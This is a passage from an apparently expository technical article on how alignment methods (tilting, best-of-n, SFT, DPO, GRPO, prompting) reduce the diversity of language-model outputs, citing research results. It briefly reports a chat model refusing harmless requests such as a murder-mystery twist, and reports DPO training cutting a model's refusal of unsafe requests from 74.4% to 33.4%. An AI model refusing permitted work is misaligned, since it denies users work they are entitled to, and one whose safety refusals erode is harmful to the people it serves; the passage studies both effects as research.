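| Filter | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Tilt, b = 0.1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| Best of four | 0.59, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.06 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.28 |

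The filter and best-of-four happen to match on both whole-distribution measures with the numbers chosen here. Best-of-four has lost more than a quarter of the variety among useful answers, but the few unhelpful responses that remain are varied enough to offset this loss in both measures. A researcher who looked only at all samples together would wrongly conclude that the two methods had the same effect.

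Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If the useful answers scored 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the tilt at b = 0.1 would leave their proportions close to the base model's, but best-of-four would give exactly the same result as before. Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was, since a response has only n chances to appear, while a tilt has no such limit. Under best-of-four, an excellent answer with a base probability of 0.001 can reach at most 0.004.

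Best-of-n and the tilt are still closely related. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares them using the factor by which best-of-n multiplies each response's probability, which is n × F(y)^(n − 1) when ties are negligible. The two methods coincide if the reward is the logarithm of F(y) and b = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore a tilt towards high rank, and a larger n acts like a weaker penalty. With 16 samples in the example, the first useful answer would have probability 0.97.

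Researchers often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to report the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound. For n = 4 it gives 0.64, while the true value in the example is 0.58. The error can be much larger. With two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that repeats among the n samples are rare, which is more typical of long answers.

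### Never zero, but often nearly single-peaked

The tilt never gives zero probability to a response that the base model could produce, since the exponential of a finite number is always positive. This is optimal under the objective J. Moving a small probability ε onto a response that has none lowers the reward by at most a fixed multiple of ε, but it reduces the penalty by about b ε log(1/ε), which is larger when ε is small enough. A response with zero probability in the base model stays at zero.

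Some researchers treat the penalty as protection against mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of its possible outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), for example, cites it for this purpose, along with an entropy bonus. But a guarantee of nonzero probability is weak protection. At b = 0.01, the example's second-best answer would appear only about once in 29,000 samples.

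GX-Chen and colleagues argue that nearly single-peaked optima are common. Their main tool is the ratio between two responses under the tilt, in which Z cancels:

log [p*(y₁)/p*(y₂)] = log [p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/b

If two responses are equally likely in the base model and differ in reward by 0.1, then at b = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same exponential gap. The effect of b depends on the scale of the rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b.

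The formula also predicts when a rare but better answer overtakes a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues test this in a simulation with two peaks. One has a reward of 0.75 and a base probability of about 0.017, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a base probability of about 0.0026. The two should be equally likely at b = 0.13, and in the simulation the more likely peak does change between b = 0.15 and b = 0.10. So b determines whether the optimum puts most of its probability on the common answer or the better one, and both get a substantial share only in a narrow range of b.

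In their other case, the two responses have equal rewards. The second term of the formula is then zero, so the responses keep their base-model ratio at every b. An unusual correct proof that was a thousand times less likely than the standard one stays a thousand times less likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. The base model had already collapsed by that standard, so alignment has not reduced the variety of good answers here, although it does when their rewards are unequal.

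GX-Chen and colleagues also asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Their formula doesn't fully explain this result, because it predicts that the trained model will keep the base model's ratio between 1 and 2. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training skewed the outputs more than the optimum would.

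Their remedy picks a common good answer as an anchor and raises the reward of every other answer that passes a quality threshold by just enough to make them all equally likely. In the invented example, with the threshold at 0.7, each useful answer would have a probability of about 0.25 and the effective number would be 4.0, up from the base model's 3.6 for useful answers. In many runs on the number task, the model then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Results on creative questions were mixed. One version raised the average number of distinct answers to 4.62, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and 4.01 for the starting model. But an embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the same as under GRPO. The method also depends heavily on the threshold, because an odd response that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one.

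### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The tilt describes where training should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause lies in the average reward itself, before any penalty is added. They study the simplest possible learner, which has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities. It improves its average reward by following the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. If aᵢ is the reward of response i minus the current average reward, then

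d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its current probability. When two responses have the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push, so it becomes even more common and its lead grows.

The effect is large in the invented example if all four useful answers get a reward of 1 and the useless ones get 0. The average reward starts at 0.5, so the first answer initially gets a push of 0.10 and the fourth gets 0.025. In a numerical solution of the equation, the first answer rises from 40% to about 96% of the useful probability by the time the useless share has fallen from 50% to 1%. A filter that removed the same useless responses would have left it at 40%. On this account, the way the learner removes bad answers can by itself eliminate almost all the variety among equally good ones.

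Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call the collapse inevitable and independent of the optimisation algorithm, because the drift depends on the update rule. Their abstract gives a different law from their theorem. In the abstract, the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, which would mean no drift between equally rewarded answers. That law is correct for the natural gradient, another standard method, which corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities. A real language model also shares its parameters across responses, so making one answer more likely can make similar answers more likely too.

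Adding the KL penalty to the objective also changes the conclusion, because the optimum is then the tilt, which exactly restores the base model's ratios between equally rewarded answers, even if b is small. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse. It is still unclear whether training reaches this optimum. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested GRPO on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, and found that it covered both regions at every positive penalty strength. In the number task of GX-Chen and colleagues, the language model nearly always failed to do so.

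An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the same gap between the optimum and what training produces. They used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a program to move through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, the first reachable by 35 paths and the second by 7. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimal program would use all 42 paths equally and reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. The program reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end almost every run went to the first. Dividing each reward by how often its endpoint occurred kept both in use. With exact probabilities, this correction makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. For the original graded rewards in the invented example, the shares would be 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21.

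Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(p‖p*). This penalises a model heavily for producing responses that the target makes very unlikely, but only mildly for missing responses that the target includes. If the target is the filtered distribution, a model that always gives the first useful answer has a reverse KL of only 0.92, while a model that gives useless responses 1% of the time has an infinite one. The forward KL, KL(p*‖p), penalises missing responses heavily and unlikely ones mildly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that reverse KL therefore locks training onto the first successful solution it finds. They add that if the objective has no entropy term, the target shrinks to the single highest-reward response.

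GX-Chen and colleagues reject the general form of this argument. In the familiar illustration, a single bell curve approximates a target with two peaks. It cannot cover both well, so minimizing reverse KL fits it to one of them. But a language model can represent many peaks, and for a model that flexible, the target itself minimizes both forward and reverse KL. The later version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore attributes the collapse to the target, whatever the training algorithm.

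Perfect training would reach the filtered target, but real training stops short of it. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models towards this target using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, and tested them on formal mathematical proofs. Models trained near the forward end were the most likely to find at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, while those trained near the reverse end were the most accurate on a single attempt. The target cannot explain this difference because it was the same for all the models.

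A training objective can also sharpen the distribution at its optimum, even when all correct answers count equally. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove this for a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The optimum is again a tilt of the base model, but the reward is replaced by a score for how much more likely a response becomes under the copy once it has been shown that answer. Common correct answers are more likely to be the ones shown, and the copy gives more probability to responses that resemble them. An answer that starts out twice as likely as an equally correct rival can therefore end up more than twice as likely. In their toy problem, self-distillation collapsed to one of the two rewarded regions at every penalty strength.

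## How fine-tuning lowers the probability of unwanted responses

The filter and the tilt describe the distributions that perfect training on a single objective would produce. In practice, developers train in stages, usually SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and each stage starts from the distribution the previous one produced.

### Supervised fine-tuning raises the examples

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of each example response:

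loss = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A language model computes next-token probabilities by scoring every token in its vocabulary, exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to sum to one. At each position in a training example, each step raises the score of the example's next token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. This calculation doesn't use any bad responses, so off-topic text loses probability only because the example gains some and the total must stay at one.

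Good answers that nobody chose as examples lose probability in the same way. If each of the 14 invented responses from the previous section has its own score, one step of size 1 on the first useful answer raises that answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.37. The second useful answer falls from 0.15 to 0.11, a loss of 28%, while the ten useless responses fall from 0.50 to 0.40 in total, a loss of 20%. The useless responses lose a smaller share because each was less likely to begin with. Shared parameters soften this effect in a real network. Training on "take acetaminophen", for example, probably also raises the probability of "take ibuprofen". For the same reason, training on many examples in plain prose should make a block of JSON less likely, even for questions outside the training data.

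With enough training, SFT makes the model match the distribution of the examples, regardless of the base model's proportions. If 80% of the example writers gave the first useful answer and 20% gave the second, the trained model would do the same. The third and fourth answers would disappear, and the effective number of responses would be 1.6, compared with 3.6 for the filter. SFT would match the filter only if the examples contained the useful answers in the same proportions as the base model's output.

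SFT is also fairly weak at removing the last few bad responses. Up to a constant, its loss is the forward KL divergence from the examples to the model, which penalises unwanted responses only mildly. A model that matches the distribution of the examples, except that it puts 1% of its probability on nonsense, has a loss only 0.01 higher than a model that matches it exactly.

### Calibration to the examples

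Since SFT moves the model towards its examples, it can raise diversity as well as lower it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. It divides the model's collision probability by that of the population the model should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the population, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population, where the number of effective choices is one over the collision probability.

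The collision probabilities of the target and the model provably differ by at most the square root of KL(target‖model), which SFT reduces. A model that fits the target closely enough therefore has similar diversity by this measure. But the bound is looser when the fit is worse, and a divergence of 0.04 still allows a difference of 0.2.

Training on a small sample can make a model's answers less varied than the population's. Suppose a population splits 50–50 on a question, and two models trained on different small samples split 70–30 and 30–70. Their average matches the population, but the chance that two answers from the same model agree (the collision probability) is 0.58 instead of 0.50. Random errors that cancel out across models always raise the average collision probability. Systematic error can lower it, for instance when a model starts out with its probability spread over options that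 few people choose.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys, using four small models already trained as assistants. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to 1. Fine-tuning on small training sets raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey. With more than roughly 3,000 human answers to train on, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

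The second test used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, and compared the structure of programs instead of their exact text. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than people did and two wrote less varied ones, with ratios between model and human variety ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

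The ratio compares only amounts of diversity, so a model that answers 30–70 where people answer 70–30 still has a perfect ratio of 1. The result also depends on having examples from the population of interest. When the examples come from one or two language models, the same convergence narrows the output towards the range of those models.

### Direct preference optimization lowers the rejected response

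Training a model to copy examples is an imprecise way to teach it what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), write that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold without repeating it in half of its answers. They add that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one, and DPO trains the model directly on such comparisons.

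The method assumes that every response has a hidden reward R, and that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rafailov and colleagues then use the tilt formula in reverse. If the trained model p is the optimal tilt of a reference model p_ref, the reward of any response must be b log[p(y)/p_ref(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when they subtract one reward from the other, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

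m = b log[p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − b log[p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)]

loss = −log σ(m)

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

b σ(−m) × [∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and, unlike SFT, explicitly lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair. It starts at 0.5 because the model and the reference are identical at first, and it shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model could degenerate.

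The reference model in DPO is normally the model after SFT, so DPO's built-in penalty keeps the trained model close to the SFT distribution rather than the base distribution. If SFT has left a good answer with almost no probability, this penalty keeps that probability low.

### Where the freed probability goes

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Suppose the preferred response starts with probability 0.10 and the rejected one with 0.05, and b = 0.1. If the preferred response's probability doubles and the rejected one's falls to a tenth of its starting value, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55. The loss also drops to 0.55 if the preferred response's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a fortieth, but then about 0.10 of probability moves from the pair to responses that no judge compared.

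*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement." The paper calls it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

The simplest experiments used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. Each model went through SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one prompt at a time, and the results are averages over ten runs. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to other spellings of yes, such as the lowercase form. The size of the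 drop is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which also depends on which tokens gain probability.

DPO can make the preferred response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement, only because responses share parameters. If every response had its own independent score, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more probable. Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the vectors that the network uses to turn its internal state into token scores.

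Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose a single number encodes how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = 1, which is the affirmative direction. A step of size 1 changes the three scores by 1, −1 and −2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If the probabilities start at 0.05 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Never", two such steps change them to about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.004.

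For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which training pairs cause the most displacement. They add up the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each response to get h⁺ and h⁻, then compute

score = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

The first term is the dot product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of h⁺. A high score means the network represents the two responses similarly. On this account, a pair of nearly identical answers is riskier than a helpful answer paired with off-topic text, which should be fairly safe.

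The effect can undo earlier training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with high scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Refusal is a separate training target from helpfulness, but the same loss trains both. DPO can lower the probability of a rejected response and still make the model's output worse overall.

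### Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't require example responses or preference pairs. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a program gives each response a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Common versions also rescale the advantages. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response according to that response's advantage.

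This procedure lowers the probability of errors that the model currently makes, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset may train against rejected responses that the model would never write. However, it can reward a good answer only when the model samples it, and an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. When all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

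A correct/incorrect check gives all correct responses the same reward, so the ideal tilt of the base model's distribution preserves the ratios between their probabilities. That result assumes a KL penalty, which developers often leave out. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the theory is still a reasonable guide without the penalty, because training starts from the base distribution and rarely runs to convergence. Their argument is plausible for short runs, but it doesn't show that the theory holds for long ones.

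Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with self-distillation on multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over four subjects, a version of Olmo 3 trained with GRPO answered 62.0% of questions correctly on one attempt and 84.0% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. With self-distillation, the figures were 69.1% and 75.5%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues interpret self-distillation's smaller gain from extra attempts as lost diversity. However, a model that guessed at random among four options would almost always pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts, so part of GRPO's advantage at 16 attempts may come from more scattered errors.

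The graph-search task, in which the model must find a path through a graph, is harder to pass by guessing. Diversity here is the number of distinct kinds of route the model uses. The teacher, a copy of the model, received several sets of correct demonstrations, some much more diverse than others, but every student ended up with low diversity. Diverse examples help under SFT because the model learns to reproduce their whole distribution. In self-distillation, they serve only as hints to the teacher, whose scores for the student's responses still reflect its existing tendencies.

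### Three training lines from one base model

Researchers have attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summarisation, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues note that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues cite later work that attributes less varied stories to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and less varied reasoning to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method, and they could investigate this with Olmo 3 because its developers released checkpoints from every training stage.

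The study covered 13 versions of one base model, each with seven billion parameters. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT examples came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

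The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested or open-ended requests. Most tasks have 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, removed any written reasoning and measured the final answers. The diversity column below gives mean embedding distance as a share of the base model's, averaged over the tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. WildBench is a set of requests from real users, and a judge model scores the responses on a scale with 0 in the middle.

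| Model | Diversity kept | GSM8K accuracy | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% | −2.0 |
| Think, after SFT | 38% | 92% | 4.3 |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 85% | 5.1 |
| Think, final | 38% | 93% | 4.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 62% | 73% | 4.5 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 77% | 5.2 |
| Instruct, final | 34% | 80% | 6.1 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 93% | 50–61% | −2.0 to −0.2 |

The Think line loses 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and changes little afterwards. The Instruct line loses 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO, ending slightly lower than Think. Sampling settings cannot account for drops this large, because the base model's diversity was only about 14% higher when Karouzos and colleagues ran it at its recommended settings instead of the shared ones.

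The loss of diversity varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. After SFT, the Instruct model had lost 8% of the base model's diversity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 73% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DPO then lowered diversity by another 48 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on HumanEval. On GSM8K, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning removed 37. The final Think model lost the most on summaries of news articles in the XSum collection, on TruthfulQA and on PRISM, which contains conversations about contested values, keeping only 20–22% of the base model's diversity on each.

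Fine-tuning did not always make wording less varied when it made meaning less varied. For story prompts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models use varied phrasing to say similar things. However, the phrase measure pools all 16 responses, so a base model that repeats itself within a single story would also score low.

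The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but for the most part they removed few bad responses. Their GSM8K accuracy ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with the base model's 56%, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Because their output distributions changed little, the 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can remove bad responses while preserving diversity.

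Some individual tasks are more informative. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit constraints such as a word limit, RL-Zero training on instruction following raised accuracy from 44.7% to 59.7% and embedding distance from 0.349 to 0.397. The final Think model reached 78.7% accuracy, but with a distance of 0.196. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve quality somewhat without reducing overall diversity, but none of the RL-Zero results shows that it can improve quality as much as the full sequence of training stages does.

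### What the comparison cannot separate

Developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. Diversity along that path fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62%, and then fell again. The Instruct line's 38% loss after SFT is therefore the net result of a large fall and a partial recovery. This is good evidence that SFT can widen a narrowed distribution, as Skobelev and colleagues also found, but it does not show how much diversity would have remained if the Instruct SFT had started from the base model.

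Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to having only two teacher models, and they advise developers to draw examples from several models with different training. This fits how SFT works, because two related teachers probably cover a small part of the possible answers. However, the lines also differ in other ways. The Instruct data omit written reasoning, include calls to software tools and use a different mix of sources, and the three teachers named in the study all come from OpenAI. A direct test would train the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or eight teachers. Karouzos and colleagues leave experiments that change the data in this way to future work.

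More sources did not help on every task. After SFT, the Instruct model was less diverse than the Think model on IFEval and WildBench, and about equally diverse on HumanEval. On TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, the Instruct model was more diverse and wrote better summaries, beating the reference summaries 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the Think model. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, it was again more diverse, but its win rate was 20%, compared with 97% for the Think model.

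The DPO stages are hard to compare for similar reasons. The Instruct model had more diversity left to lose, and it also trained on different pairs, including multi-turn conversations. Its loss was larger even in relative terms, at 37% of its remaining diversity compared with about 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because both responses in a pair were already close to the model's usual output, which makes the gradient small. They describe the gradient as proportional to the gap in implied reward between the two responses. But in the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the implied reward of the preferred response rises relative to that of the other. Similar responses could still produce a small gradient, because the formula subtracts the gradient of one response's log-probability from that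 of the other, and the two would nearly cancel. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure this.

Each line also represents a single training run. The drops of 62% and 38% are probably too large to be due to chance. The changes of four or five points during reinforcement learning, up for Think and down for Instruct, are much less reliable.

### Switching off written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' outputs narrow so sharply because the models reason before each answer, which could lead every sample to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each response so that the models answered at once. They report that this did not restore diversity for any task or training stage, apart from small increases on IFEval and story writing, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the models' weights.

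Their own detailed results contradict this for summarisation. Embedding distance rose on all three summarisation tasks, and it did so after every stage of training. The table gives the figures for the final model, with the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary:

| Task | Measure | Base | Think | Think, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Distance | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
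| | Win rate | 26.0% | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Distance | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| | Win rate | 47.7% | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum | Distance | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| | Win rate | 26.7% | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Turning off reasoning recovered about 84% of the lost distance on TL;DR, 69% on CNN/DailyMail and 21% on XSum. On mathematics and code, the distance stayed about the same or fell further, so the general conclusion holds better for those tasks.

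Quality fell on all three summarisation tasks, which suggests that at least some of the recovered variety consists of bad summaries. On TL;DR, the model without reasoning was less diverse than the base model and also had a lower win rate. The XSum result is more promising, since the distance between summaries nearly doubled while the judge still preferred about three-quarters of them to the reference, but the whole increase could come from the summaries that lost. If pairs of winning summaries stayed 0.092 apart, as in the original Think model, pairs with at least one losing summary would need an average distance of only about 0.26 to account for the increase. Measuring the distance among winning summaries alone would show whether any of the recovered variety consists of good summaries.

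## How prompting suppresses the same content without training

A prompt changes x, the text on which every next-token probability depends, without changing the model's parameters. A user can therefore make a stray block of JSON unlikely by making the text look like a document that doesn't contain JSON.

### Choosing the document

A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose every text belongs to some kind of document d, such as an assistant's transcript, a quiz or a forum thread. The probability of a response is then an average over the kinds of document that could contain the prompt:

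p(y | x) = Σ p(d | x) p(y | d, x)

Suppose a bare question has a 10% chance of coming from a helpful assistant's transcript and a 90% chance of coming from something else. Responses are useless 5% of the time in transcripts and 55% of the time elsewhere, so half of the base model's responses are useless. The user then puts worked examples before the question, each 20 times as probable in a transcript as elsewhere. One example raises the probability of a transcript to 69%. Three raise it to 99.9%, which reduces the share of useless responses from 50% to about 5%.

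Adding more examples to the prompt would hardly lower the probability of useless responses further, because those that remain also occur in assistant transcripts. In this model, the prompt filters documents rather than individual responses, so the responses found in transcripts keep their relative proportions and the range of answers among them need not narrow. But a good answer that occurs mainly in other documents becomes less likely, as the useless responses there do. For example, the short advice to take a hot bath, drink fluids and rest would probably become rarer, because it reads more like a forum reply than an assistant's answer.

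### Inside the URIAL prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the URIAL prompt, which Lake and colleagues used in their comparison. Lin and colleagues had observed that base models often respond to an instruction by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a way people dislike.

The prompt has 1,011 tokens and opens with an instruction block adapted from the one Meta suggests for Llama 2 Chat. The block describes the document as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. It also describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, calls for well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone, and rules out harmful content.

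Three question-answer pairs follow. In the first, a user wants to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests reporting the theft. In the second, a detective wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the answer lists six techniques. In the third, the answer lists five kinds of renewable energy. Both lists number each item and give it a topic and some details, and both answers end by offering further help. Lin and colleagues chose this style because ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists. The examples therefore demonstrate a particular style as well as helpfulness.

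Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with simpler prompts on 800 ordinary instructions, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The plain examples have short, unstyled answers. The retrieved examples are chosen from a collection of 800,000 for their similarity to each new question.

| Version | Helpfulness | Clarity | Depth | Words |
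|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 3.05 | 3.83 | 2.69 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 87 |
| Base, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.62 | 157 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 3.88 | 200 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.10 | 4.83 | 3.91 | 247 |

Plain examples nearly halved the length of the answers and raised clarity by half a point. Lin and colleagues say that such examples help a base model avoid repetition and irrelevant content. Yet they account for less than a quarter of URIAL's gain in helpfulness, which suggests that most of the gain comes from fuller, better-organised answers rather than from removing such content. The two effects are hard to separate, because the plain examples also shortened the answers, which may have made them less helpful.

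The exact questions in the examples seem to matter little. With a different set of three examples in the same style, Mistral's average score across all rated qualities was 4.64 instead of 4.63. Using eight examples instead of three made Llama 2's answers to harmful requests much safer but slightly lowered its other scores.

URIAL also scored higher on helpfulness than the fine-tuned versions of stronger base models, with 4.57 against 4.36 for Mistral and 4.72 against 4.50 for the largest Llama 2. Lake and colleagues found the opposite for the small Llama 2, where the chat model was clearly more helpful. Lin and colleagues ran the chat models with their developers' recommended system prompts and report that the largest one refused harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery. Such refusals and the studies' different questions may each explain part of the disagreement.

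### Which tokens alignment changes

Lin and colleagues also compared base and aligned models token by token. They first had the aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. Llama 2 ranked Llama 2 Chat's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

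Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions "shifted". Shifted positions made up 5–8% of the total across three pairs of models, and many held words that set the style or expressed caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Factual words were mostly unshifted. For example, once an answer about a Chihuahua had begun "Thank you for asking! The", the base model's first choice for the next word was already the breed's name. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth, on average, in the base model's list.

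This is good evidence that the base model can continue a helpful answer, but weaker evidence that it would begin one. When it predicts the fiftieth token, it is already conditioned on 49 tokens of an assistant's answer, which are a very good prompt. A few shifted tokens can also change most of a response. If the first word is "Sorry" instead of "Sure", most of what follows will be different, even if every later token is unshifted.

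Ranks also hide changes in diversity. Suppose the base model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the aligned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The position still counts as unshifted, even though the effective number of tokens has fallen from 3.0 to 1.1.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, avoids this problem by comparing whole next-token distributions. It measures their difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. On problems from a mathematics competition, the divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under the DAPO training recipe and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why most of its distributions were nearly unchanged. However, any competent model can predict much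 of a mathematical derivation, so high percentages are easier to reach there than in advice or stories.

SFT appears to change a model's output distribution more than reinforcement learning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method and found broader shifts after SFT than after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Many of the tokens that SFT shifted were formatting and descriptive words, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". This fits the results for Olmo 3, where versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's diversity.

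### The branching factor

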